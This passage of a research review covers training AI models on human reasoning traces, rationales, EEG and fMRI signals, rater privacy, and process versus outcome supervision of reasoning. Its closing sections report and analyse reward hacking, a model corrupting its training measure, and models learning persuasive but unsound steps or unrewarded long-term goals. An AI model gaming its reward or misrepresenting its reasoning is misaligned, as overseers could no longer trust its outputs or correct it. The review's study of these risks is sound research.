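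Nisbett and Wilson (1977) are more pessimistic in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly.

In an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to tie together two hanging cords too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, the experimenter casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Those who had also seen a useless hint all credited that one instead.

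Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their own behavior as an outsider would, by naming a plausible cause. The explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

Ericsson and Simon reply that these results fit their theory. Most of the questions came after the event, and many were about causes that people had never attended to. A shopper who never thought about position has no memory of it to report. Nisbett and Wilson agree with them that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached.

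Developers collecting training data need to separate speech during a task from explanations given afterwards. A think-aloud recording is a process trace, but a reason that a rater writes after choosing a response is a justification and may not describe how they chose.

Even proper think-aloud instructions can change what people do. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added numbers in their heads. It had no clear effect on anagrams or visual puzzles. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts trouble with mental addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, but not with gambles. However, only six students did each task in each condition. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the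 think-aloud method*, cite a later analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior. Russo and colleagues found that reports given after each problem did worse, with substantial forgetting or invention on all four tasks, even though students gave them immediately.

But people's explanations of their choices aren't always wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports experiments in which people said how much weight they had given each feature of the options. Across the experiments, the average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fit their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as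 expected by chance.

### Recording reasoning at scale

Think-aloud studies used to be small because someone had to analyze every transcript by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues automated the analysis. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, a player could divide 8 by 8, subtract the result from 7 and multiply by 4.

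A speech recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the player considered, including the ones they abandoned. The researchers discarded unusable recordings, most of which contained no relevant speech, leaving 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

Two of the researchers also analyzed 50 attempts by hand, which took an average of just over eight hours each. At that pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyzed it in less than two hours for $74. The model agreed with the researchers less than they agreed with each other, so individual graphs should be read with some caution.

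The graphs distinguish failures that look identical in the final result. People solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Of those who failed, 47% had never tried dividing. They would get the same outcome label as players who tried division with the wrong numbers, although the two groups need different help.

Talking may have made the game slightly harder. People who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, compared with 53% for a silent group on the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). They also took slightly longer, averaging 125 seconds rather than 118. But the two groups found the same problems difficult, so there is no sign that talking changed their approach.

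Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether speech helps researchers work out how someone makes decisions. In their data, 72 people thought aloud before making each of 19 choices between two risky options. A language model wrote short programs to predict each person's choices. In one condition, its prompt contained only some of the person's choices, and in the other it also included what the person had said. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices left out of the prompt.

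Adding the transcripts improved these scores for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4% of participants, it changed the kind of program that fit best. The most common change was from a program that directly compared the two options to one that first combined each option's amounts and probabilities into an overall value. The two kinds can predict the same choices, so researchers often can't tell from choices alone which one a person is using.

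The 69.4% figure is hard to interpret without a control. The search for programs involves chance, so running it twice on the same choices might produce different kinds of program. Xie and colleagues don't report how often that happens, or what happens when the language model receives another participant's transcript. The ten held-out choices also aren't a fully independent test, because they used them to guide the search and pick the best program.

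Both studies modeled people rather than training an AI assistant. They suggest that speech contains information about reasoning that final answers lack, but not that training a model on speech would improve its reasoning.

### Learning thoughts along with actions

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) used artificial data to train a program, or agent, to imitate thoughts as well as actions. The agent moves through nine simulated rooms and carries out written missions, such as opening a door and then putting a ball next to a box. It sees only a small area in front of it. A solver with hand-written rules supplied a million demonstrations, and the researchers translated the solver's internal plans into short sentences, such as "open red door to explore".

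One part of the agent learns to produce the thought, and another learns to choose an action based on it. The loss at each step is:

loss = −α ln P(demonstrated thought) − ln P(demonstrated action, given the thought)

The number α sets the weight of the thought term in the loss, and Hu and Clune set it to 2. If the agent gives the demonstrated thought a probability of 0.5 and the demonstrated action a probability of 0.8, the loss is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61. Behavioral cloning imitates only actions, so its loss has no thought term.

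The agent learned faster than one trained with behavioral cloning and completed more missions by the end of training. Its advantage grew on missions longer or more complex than those it had trained on. A version with almost the same network but no loss on thoughts also did worse, so the network's size doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers supplied the solver's thoughts during testing, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions, which means its failures came mostly from bad plans.

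Readable thoughts also let the researchers stop the agent before it did something unsafe. They declared certain actions unsafe, such as touching anything red, and halted the agent when its thoughts showed it was about to take one. This prevented nearly all unsafe actions.

Human speech would be a harder test because people leave things out, whereas the artificial thoughts stated the solver's actual plan at every step, apart from some random noise that the researchers added. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos in which people talk while they play games or do other tasks. Those people are speaking to an audience, and according to Ericsson and Simon, making speech understandable to others takes extra mental work. They may also say things unrelated to the task, such as asking viewers to subscribe.

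### Reasons written after the verdict

Written reasons are easier to collect than recordings, especially if a language model writes them. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave a small language model pairs of responses with their preference labels and had it explain each preference. They then trained language models with DPO, adding a loss term for predicting the explanation.

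On a dataset called Orca, training on 3,000 pairs with reasons worked about as well as training on 9,000 without. In both cases, another AI model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's about 60% of the time. With more data, the model trained on reasons reached 66%, while the model trained on labels alone leveled off. The model trained on reasons also gave responses less than a fifth as long and answered slightly more trivia questions correctly (35.7%, compared with 34.9%).

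When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched the pairs, the resulting model lost 99% of its comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons. Much of that margin probably comes from the harm done by irrelevant reasons, since the model trained on the original reasons beat the label-only model only a little over 60% of the time.

These reasons also contain no new information about the rater. The model that wrote them was given only the text and the label, like an outsider explaining why a shopper chose a pair of stockings. It might have produced a sensible reason for the choice of the rambling passage about mayonnaise, but that reason wouldn't have shown whether the remark about weapons had amused the rater. The labels in Just and colleagues' other dataset, UltraFeedback, were generated by AI, so there are no human reasons behind them. The improvement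 probably comes from what the language model had already learned about what makes a response good. Consistent with this, general reasons such as clarity and conciseness led to faster learning than detailed ones.

*RationalRewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to generated images, training a reward model on machine-written reasons for preference labels. On three benchmarks, the model predicted preferences much better than open-source reward models that output only a score.

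Training on people's reasons has had mixed results. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) used three datasets in which people had highlighted the words or sentences that justified a label. These highlights are called rationales. Like written reasons, they justify a label but don't show what the person read first or hesitated over.

The usual method trains one network to select the text that people selected, and a second network to answer using only that text. Carton and colleagues compared this method with a classifier trained on labels alone and with their own adjusted versions.

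| Task | Labels only | Usual training on highlights | Best adjusted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The usual method lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The adjusted versions treated highlights more loosely. Some penalized the network more for missing a highlighted word than for including an extra one, some selected whole sentences, and some marked text as important without hiding the rest. Their gains over labels alone were statistically significant for MultiRC and FEVER but not for E-SNLI. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best of up to 72 versions for each task.

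Loose treatment probably helps because highlights leave out information that a model needs. In one example, a person checking whether the film company Legendary Entertainment was a subsidiary of Warner Bros. didn't highlight that Legendary belonged to a Chinese company, Wanda Group.

On MultiRC, showing a trained classifier only the highlighted sentences raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. It answered the other 26% of examples wrongly, though it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full text. Carton and colleagues tried training without the highlights that led to wrong answers, but this didn't help, possibly because it left less data to learn from.

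Highlights can also reveal the answer. In E-SNLI, the highlighting instructions depended on the label, so a classifier given the highlights could learn to predict the label from the pattern of highlighting rather than the meaning of the sentences.

### Polished reasoning and real speech

Few published language models seem to have learned from recordings of people thinking aloud, even in 2025 and 2026. Sarch and colleagues trained one on raw gaze and speech, and the training made it less accurate. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a model trained on about 5,000 hours of spoken dialogue, but its think-aloud text appears to come from prompting a language model. Wurgaft and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far, and it produced only about 170 hours of usable recordings.

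Machine-written thoughts can differ greatly from human ones. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a student's latest remark and asked it to write what a novice would say next. When one student's remark was only "Two atoms", the model worked through the whole problem.

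The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem and the student's work made its remarks slightly closer in meaning to what the student said next, but also longer and even more coherent.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of steps right, but it gave them an average chance of 69%, or 83% when it had more information. Its forecasts were little better than guessing at identifying which steps a student would get right. Asking for a yes-or-no prediction reduced the overestimate from 33 points to 6, or from 47 to 20 with more information, but didn't make the predictions much more useful.

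The study covered only ten students and used very simple prompts. Newer models or more detailed instructions might produce better results. Borchers and colleagues suspect the problem comes from training text, because models learn from many solutions written by experts, who leave out their confusion and mistakes. Training on real think-aloud recordings might help.

### Are hesitations and dead ends worth learning?

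Unlike a simulated student, an assistant that has to solve the problem shouldn't make a student's mistakes, but it may still need to see some failed attempts in training. In an early version of Thought Cloning, the agent always acted on the solver's correct thoughts during training, so it never practiced recovering from a mistake. During testing it had to rely on its own thoughts, and when these were wrong, it kept switching between bad plans without trying anything new.

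Hu and Clune solved this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training, which greatly improved performance. They noticed the problem during development and didn't set out to test the value of dead ends. The mistakes were also the agent's own, and a model may learn more by recovering from errors it tends to make, so the result doesn't show that human mistakes would have worked as well.

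Recordings of human dead ends seem most useful when they also show how the person recovered. Suppose a player trying to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 adds 8, 8 and 7 to get 23, sees that 23 and 4 can't make 24, and then looks for a way to make 6, because 6 times 4 is 24. A model could learn from this when to abandon an approach and how to work backward from the goal. Wurgaft and colleagues found that people solved 65% of problems when they set one intermediate goal of this kind and 53% when they set none. People tended to try more operations in failed attempts, and a model trained on those attempts could learn to search aimlessly.

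Training on the complete transcript would also teach the model to make the first mistake, because training raises the probability of every word in the transcript. A developer could avoid this by keeping the failed attempt in the model's input but applying the loss only to the recovery.

Hesitations are less useful as text to imitate, because a model that learns to write "um" before a difficult step hasn't learned what makes the step difficult. Developers could instead treat pauses as response times and use them to find steps that someone should check. But a pause doesn't reveal what the person was thinking. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to stop talking when a task puts a heavy load on memory, so transcripts may contain the least information about the steps people found hardest.

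## Brain and body signals as supervision

People often stop talking when a task gets hard, but brain recordings can still capture responses they don't notice or choose not to report. Researchers have trained models on these recordings in two ways. One is to train a model to predict the brain activity, so that its internal features come to encode some of the same information. The other is to train a decoder, a program that detects a signal such as approval in the recording, and use its output in place of a label.

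### Fitting a model to brain activity

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of audio from 27 radio stories. The recordings show how people process speech rather than how they reach a verdict, because the listeners weren't judging anything.

The researchers started with three speech models that tend to represent how words sound better than what they mean. Such a model may treat "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god". They added a layer that predicts activity in each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and trained it together with the model to reduce this loss:

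brain loss = sum over voxels of (predicted activity − recorded activity)²

Each listener had 30,000 to 50,000 voxels with a clear enough signal to use. Blood oxygen responds slowly, so the program matched each scan to the preceding seconds of audio. It trained a separate model for each listener.

Brain-tuning improved performance on almost every task tested, including recognizing speech and identifying words. The exception was recognizing emotion, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. In two of the three models, features also became about 30% better at predicting new recordings from brain regions that process language.

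Moussa and colleagues also checked whether the models had changed how they represent speech. They removed everything in a model's features that simple properties of the sound could predict, then measured how much worse the rest predicted brain activity. If the correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, those properties would account for 75% of the original correlation. In language regions, this share fell for all three models, which suggests that they now relied more on meaning.

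The controls were stronger than in most gaze studies. Training on scans paired with the wrong audio generally made the models worse, and further training on the stories without scans changed little. But training a speech model to match the internal features of a text model also helped on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. A text model may therefore supply some of the same information without a scanner. At the prices Banville and colleagues estimated, 6.4 hours of fMRI costs about $6,000 to $7,000.

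Much of the later work aims to predict brain activity rather than to build better assistants. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) trained one model on three people's recordings together. This model predicted a new person's brain activity as well as the original model did with only a fifth as much data from that person, and it also improved on tasks that depend on meaning. *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict new people's responses to speech from little or no data about them. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) extends the approach to recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface.

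### Making a model less brain-like

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried the opposite experiment. They trained three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama) to keep predicting words well while becoming worse at predicting the brain activity of people reading the same text. They added a layer that learned to predict the brain scans from the model's features. During training, they reversed the correction that would normally pass from this layer to the model, so the model learned to discard the information the layer used.

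The control models went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed clearly in how well they predicted brain activity. On more than 200 language tests, the control models outperformed the others significantly more often. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to resemble the brain to be good at language. A simpler explanation is that brain activity during reading reflects grammar and meaning, so removing whatever in the model predicts that activity also removes some of the model's information about grammar and meaning. In that case, the model would have had the useful information before any training on brain scans.

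They also trained models to become more brain-like. These models beat the control models in every setting, but did better than the original models in most settings and worse in others. The comparison with the original models is better evidence of whether brain data is worth adding, because training on shuffled scans may have harmed the control models.

### A null result on moral judgment

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four language models on fMRI recordings, on labels from ETHICS (a public test of moral judgment), or on both. The recordings were of people who had read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was on a four-point scale. The table gives average accuracy on the part of ETHICS that covers everyday morality.

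| Model | Labels only | Labels and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

None of these differences means much, because accuracy varied widely between training runs. For RoBERTa-large trained on labels, the two-standard-deviation range was about 50% to 92%.

The training also did not improve the models' predictions of brain activity. For BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.217 before training and 0.213 after training on both sources. The models apparently learned little from the scans, so we can't tell from this experiment whether learning more from them would have improved the models' moral judgment. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there was too little data. Because fMRI is noisy, they recommend recording a few people for at least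 tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds.

### Decoding a preference from EEG

A decoder only has to recover one judgment, so it does not need to match thousands of voxels. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) developed Cognitive Preference Optimization, which infers preferences from EEG recorded while people read. They used an existing dataset in which 12 people read 400 sentences from movie reviews and tried to judge whether each was positive, negative or neutral.

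The method has three stages:

1. A decoder based on Llama 3 8B receives a sentence and the reader's EEG for each word. It learns from labeled pairs to give positive sentences higher scores than neutral or negative ones, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model.
2. The decoder scores new pairs of sentences, and the higher-scoring sentence in each counts as preferred.
3. A second language model, GPT-2 large, trains on these inferred preferences with DPO, the method that skips the reward model.

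The table shows how often the decoder picked the right sentence on pairs it hadn't trained on.

| Decoder input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |

Adding EEG raised the decoder's accuracy by 2.5 to 3.6 points over text alone. The benefit looks larger in the comparison with noise, because noise lowered accuracy. EEG from a different sentence would be a better control.

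Harada and Oseki then compared EEG feedback with explicit human ratings. Only 47 of the sentences had ratings, which gave 506 pairs. They restricted every method to those pairs, and GPT-4o judged which trained model wrote more positive reviews. The model trained on EEG feedback did about as well as the one trained on human ratings, or slightly better. But it also did about as well as a model trained on the text-only decoder's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the small gain in decoding led to a better language model.

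The task was also easy. Before any training, GPT-2 already wrote positive reviews more than 70% of the time when given the prompt used in training. And the correct answer for each pair came from the sentences' sentiment labels, not from the readers, so a reader who disliked gushing reviews would still count as preferring them.

A decoder that is given text can also learn to ignore brain data. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to use a small Llama model to work out from fMRI what people were hearing. The model largely bypassed the brain signal and predicted plausible text instead. The paper calls for all such work to include "blind" controls, which test how well a decoder does without usable brain data.

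### Satisfaction and error signals

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people as they judged whether AI-generated images matched written prompts. Each person judged 130 images, pressing a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder predicted the choice with 80.7% accuracy from EEG recorded before the button press. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press, so the decoder probably wasn't just detecting the hand movement.

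This figure may be higher than a decoder would achieve in ordinary use. Participants rated each image twice, and the researchers excluded images that a participant rated differently the second time. Responses to those images are probably the hardest to decode, but they are also where a brain signal might add the most information beyond a click.

Zhang and colleagues use the decoder to steer an image generator without training the generator. If the decoder estimates that the person is probably unsatisfied, a language model rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. They designed the system for people who can't easily speak or type, such as some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), but all ten participants were healthy. Someone who can press a button could give the same answer more accurately that way.

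Error signals could be more useful because they don't require people to stop and answer. When someone sees a mistake, EEG often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), this response is involuntary, and earlier systems mostly used it only to flag whether an error had occurred.

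Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, turned a person's brain signals into a continuous reward for a robot. A decoder estimates the probability that the person has seen an error, and the robot receives one minus that probability, in addition to rewards for completing the task. If the estimated probability is 80%, this part of the reward is 0.2.

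A simulated robot arm had to move a can past four obstacles. With EEG feedback, it did better than with task rewards alone and often came close to an arm trained with a detailed hand-written reward. Even decoders only slightly better than chance were often good enough, presumably because their errors partly average out over many attempts.

Kim trained a simulated arm by replaying EEG from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. This shows that a robot can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that people would react to the simulated arm's mistakes or keep reacting after watching thousands of attempts.

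### What an hour of recording buys

Mineault and colleagues propose that brain data is worth collecting only if it reveals something that behavior can't or provides more information per dollar than behavior does. They cite estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second and that a wide range of overt behavior carries at most about 10.

Most brain recordings carry less information per second. In the surveyed studies, fMRI reached 6.95 bits per second when decoding text and 3.24 when identifying what people saw. EEG reached 1.31 when people spelled freely. One EEG system reached 16.86, but it relies on people looking at flickering targets and detects the matching rhythm in their brains. This lets people type with their eyes, and it provides little information about how they make judgments. Electrodes implanted in the brain reached 13.33 bits per second for speech, but they require surgery.

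The gap is wider when price is included. The table combines these rates with the recording prices from Banville and colleagues, using the lower price for fMRI. The figures for speech and other behavior use an assumed pay of $20 an hour, the rate in Sarch and colleagues' gaze experiment. The brain recording prices exclude participant pay, which would add to their cost.

| Source | Bits per second | Cost per hour | Bits per dollar |
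|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | $20 | about 7,000 |
| Other overt behavior | 10 | $20 | 1,800 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 6.95 | $935 | 27 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.31 | $263 | 18 |

These figures are rough, because the rates come from very different tasks and not every bit is useful for training. Preference labeling uses very little of what people could express. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a rater who takes 11 seconds, the average in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, provides at most 0.09 bits per second. Asking raters to talk would be a much cheaper way to learn more from each judgment than recording brain or body signals.

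Zhang and colleagues' decoder was 80.7% accurate. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, it would provide about 0.29 bits per judgment, compared with one bit for the button press. Recording 130 judgments took about an hour and a half, which at $263 an hour comes to $3 each. That is about $10 per bit, while an ordinary preference label costs around $1.

### When behavior isn't enough

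The price matters less if people can't report what a developer wants to know. Someone with ALS may have clear preferences but no easy way to express them. A person watching a robot may notice a dozen small errors and have time to mention only one. People also can't be relied on to report hidden states such as insincerity.

In all these cases, the decoder needs labels to learn from. Harada and Oseki trained theirs on labeled sentences, and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on button presses. If behavior can't reveal a state, researchers have no direct way to label it or to check the decoder. They could create the state artificially, for example by telling participants to lie, but a decoder trained on instructed lies might fail on real ones.

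*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes using brain data to train general-purpose AI models, but reports no experiment. It argues that because everything people write or say originates in the brain, brain recordings might contain information about values, doubts and rejected alternatives that never appears in the final text. The weak point is that a scanner may not be able to pick up this information even if the brain contains it.

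One of Donoso's two methods adds a brain signal to the usual training objective:

objective = reward model's score + α × brain signal − β × penalty for drifting from the original model

The signal would come from brain regions that respond to reward and value, and α and β weight the terms. Donoso also suggests recording heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. During training, the model produces new responses that nobody has read in a scanner, so another model might have to predict the brain signal. A prediction made from the text alone, like synthetic gaze, couldn't show how a particular rater reacted.

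The other method would record people as they reason. If their brain activity suggested confidence in an approach, the AI model would continue with it; otherwise, it would try another. Donoso acknowledges that hard problems can take people days, much longer than anyone can spend in a scanner. Inferring a thought from activity in one brain region is also difficult, since the same region can be active for several reasons.

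### Raters' privacy

An EEG recorded while a rater chooses a response may contain information about the rater's health, whereas a click records only the choice. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on many people's brain recordings that needed only five further examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. A company that recorded raters to learn their preferences could later run such a model on the same recordings.

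Raters can't easily give informed consent to brain recording, because nobody can tell them everything their data might reveal. Future discoveries could extract new signals from existing recordings, which Donoso counts as an advantage. Hanley and colleagues point out that developers already reuse brain data that hospitals and laboratories collected decades ago for other purposes, and that the rules are fragmented and unclear. Raters can also keep an opinion to themselves, but they can't suppress an involuntary error response in a brain recording.

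Other traces raise milder versions of the same problem. Webcam eye tracking requires a camera pointed at the worker's face, often at home, and an employer could use gaze or timing data to monitor effort.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some of these uses by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A company that used EEG to infer whether its paid raters were satisfied could therefore be breaking the law. The ban less clearly covers detecting that a rater has noticed an error, and it doesn't cover logging response times unless the company uses them to infer emotions. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, so a method could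 be legal in a university laboratory but illegal in a company's routine labeling work.

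## Judging a model's steps, and supervising models that exceed their supervisors

Step labels judge a model's reasoning one step at a time. Their supporters hope to use them to supervise models whose final answers people can't easily check. Traces might also help with this problem.

### The argument for judging steps

One of Ought's two reasons for supervising a model's steps instead of its results is that many important tasks have no results to learn from. A developer soon finds out whether a video kept people watching, but has to wait decades to learn whether a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects was right. People already rely on sound steps in such cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

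The other reason is that a model trained on results learns to produce whatever the measure rewards. For a very capable model, corrupting the measure could become easier than doing the task. Ought hopes to avoid this by building systems from parts that people approve because they understand what each one does.

Ought also expects strong pressure the other way, toward end-to-end training. Once developers track an overall score, they can almost always raise it by adjusting all the system's parts together, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. Researchers in computer vision and language processing started with structured systems and replaced them with networks trained end to end, which did much better.

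The argument for judging a model's steps has weak points, because a written step is itself the result of earlier thinking. If a model thinks for an hour and then proposes a step, a supervisor who rates the proposal has seen none of that thinking. Rewarding proposals that look good could teach the model to write persuasive ones. The model could also develop long-term goals that nobody rewarded, since thinking about the future helps it predict which proposals a supervisor will approve.

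Judging steps could also make a model much less useful. Suppose a model that is designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier how it hardens its bolts. This may be the right question, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether it is better than many other reasonable questions. To give useful feedback, they might have to redo much of the model's work.

### The first experiments

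In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two approaches on grade-school math problems. One model learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the correct answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

The researchers also trained scorers, models that rate solutions so that a program can pick the best of 96. One learned from outcome labels, while another started from an outcome-trained scorer and then learned from 9,856 step labels. The last column of the table gives the share of correct-answer solutions in which people found a faulty step.

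| Model learned from | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two models got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on final answers reasoned badly much more often. In one case, it had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

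The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise because raters often disagreed. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters found a mistake, the figures in the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%.

The step labels made little difference, as the last two rows show. The outcome-trained scorer had apparently learned to judge steps anyway. Its ratings agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than math, where bad reasoning can be a better way to get a high rating.

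*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit on harder math problems. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a scorer learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27.

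When the step-trained scorer picked from 1,860 solutions to each problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained scorer and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label varied. To avoid the cost of more human labels, they used the large step-trained scorer to label the solutions. Scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data tested.

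Labelers stopped at the first mistake, so step labels and outcome labels contain the same information about a correct solution. For a wrong solution, step labels also show where the first mistake is. If that mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location gives about 3.3 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from the right-or-wrong label.

Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores. Their result shows that step labels can produce a better judge, but a model trained to get high scores from that judge might learn to exploit its mistakes.

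### Reasoning models trained on final answers

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason well without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for using the required format. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the program compared each response's reward with the group's average:

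advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the right format, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Every step in a response gets the same advantage, whether the step is useful or pointless.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a difficult math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks, whether trained on steps or outcomes, because it had seen reward hacking. This happens when a model earns a high reward in ways its developers don't want. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the project's failed attempts, adds that DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was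 correct.

When DeepSeek rewarded only answers, the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### When outcome labels are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally harder than learning from steps. Their method assigns a reward to every possible step so that the totals match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible:

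minimize the sum over recorded attempts of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H − R)²

Here H is the number of steps, r₁ to r_H are the estimated step rewards, and R is the recorded total. If step A followed by step B earns 2 points, and A followed by C earns 1, then B must be worth one point more than C, although nobody scored either step. With enough attempts that share steps, a program can work out which steps lead to high totals.

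Ignoring constants, the error in predicting a new model's average total is at most:

H^1.5 × √(C × log(M) / N)

N is the number of recorded attempts, and M is the number of reward rules the program considers. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a step in a given situation to how often the recorded attempts contain that step. With C fixed, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

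The coverage condition is a serious problem for language models. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the recorded attempts take the right action half the time at each one. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, a model that always acts correctly has a C of 2. But a language model's situation includes all the text so far, so different choices never lead back to the same situation. The ratio doubles at every step, so C reaches 2²⁰, about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting, their measure of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences.

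The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards are meant to measure sound reasoning, the assumption fails for the face-mask solution, which earned full marks despite a faulty step. Outcome labels might therefore be enough to train a model to get answers right but a poor way to train it to reason well.

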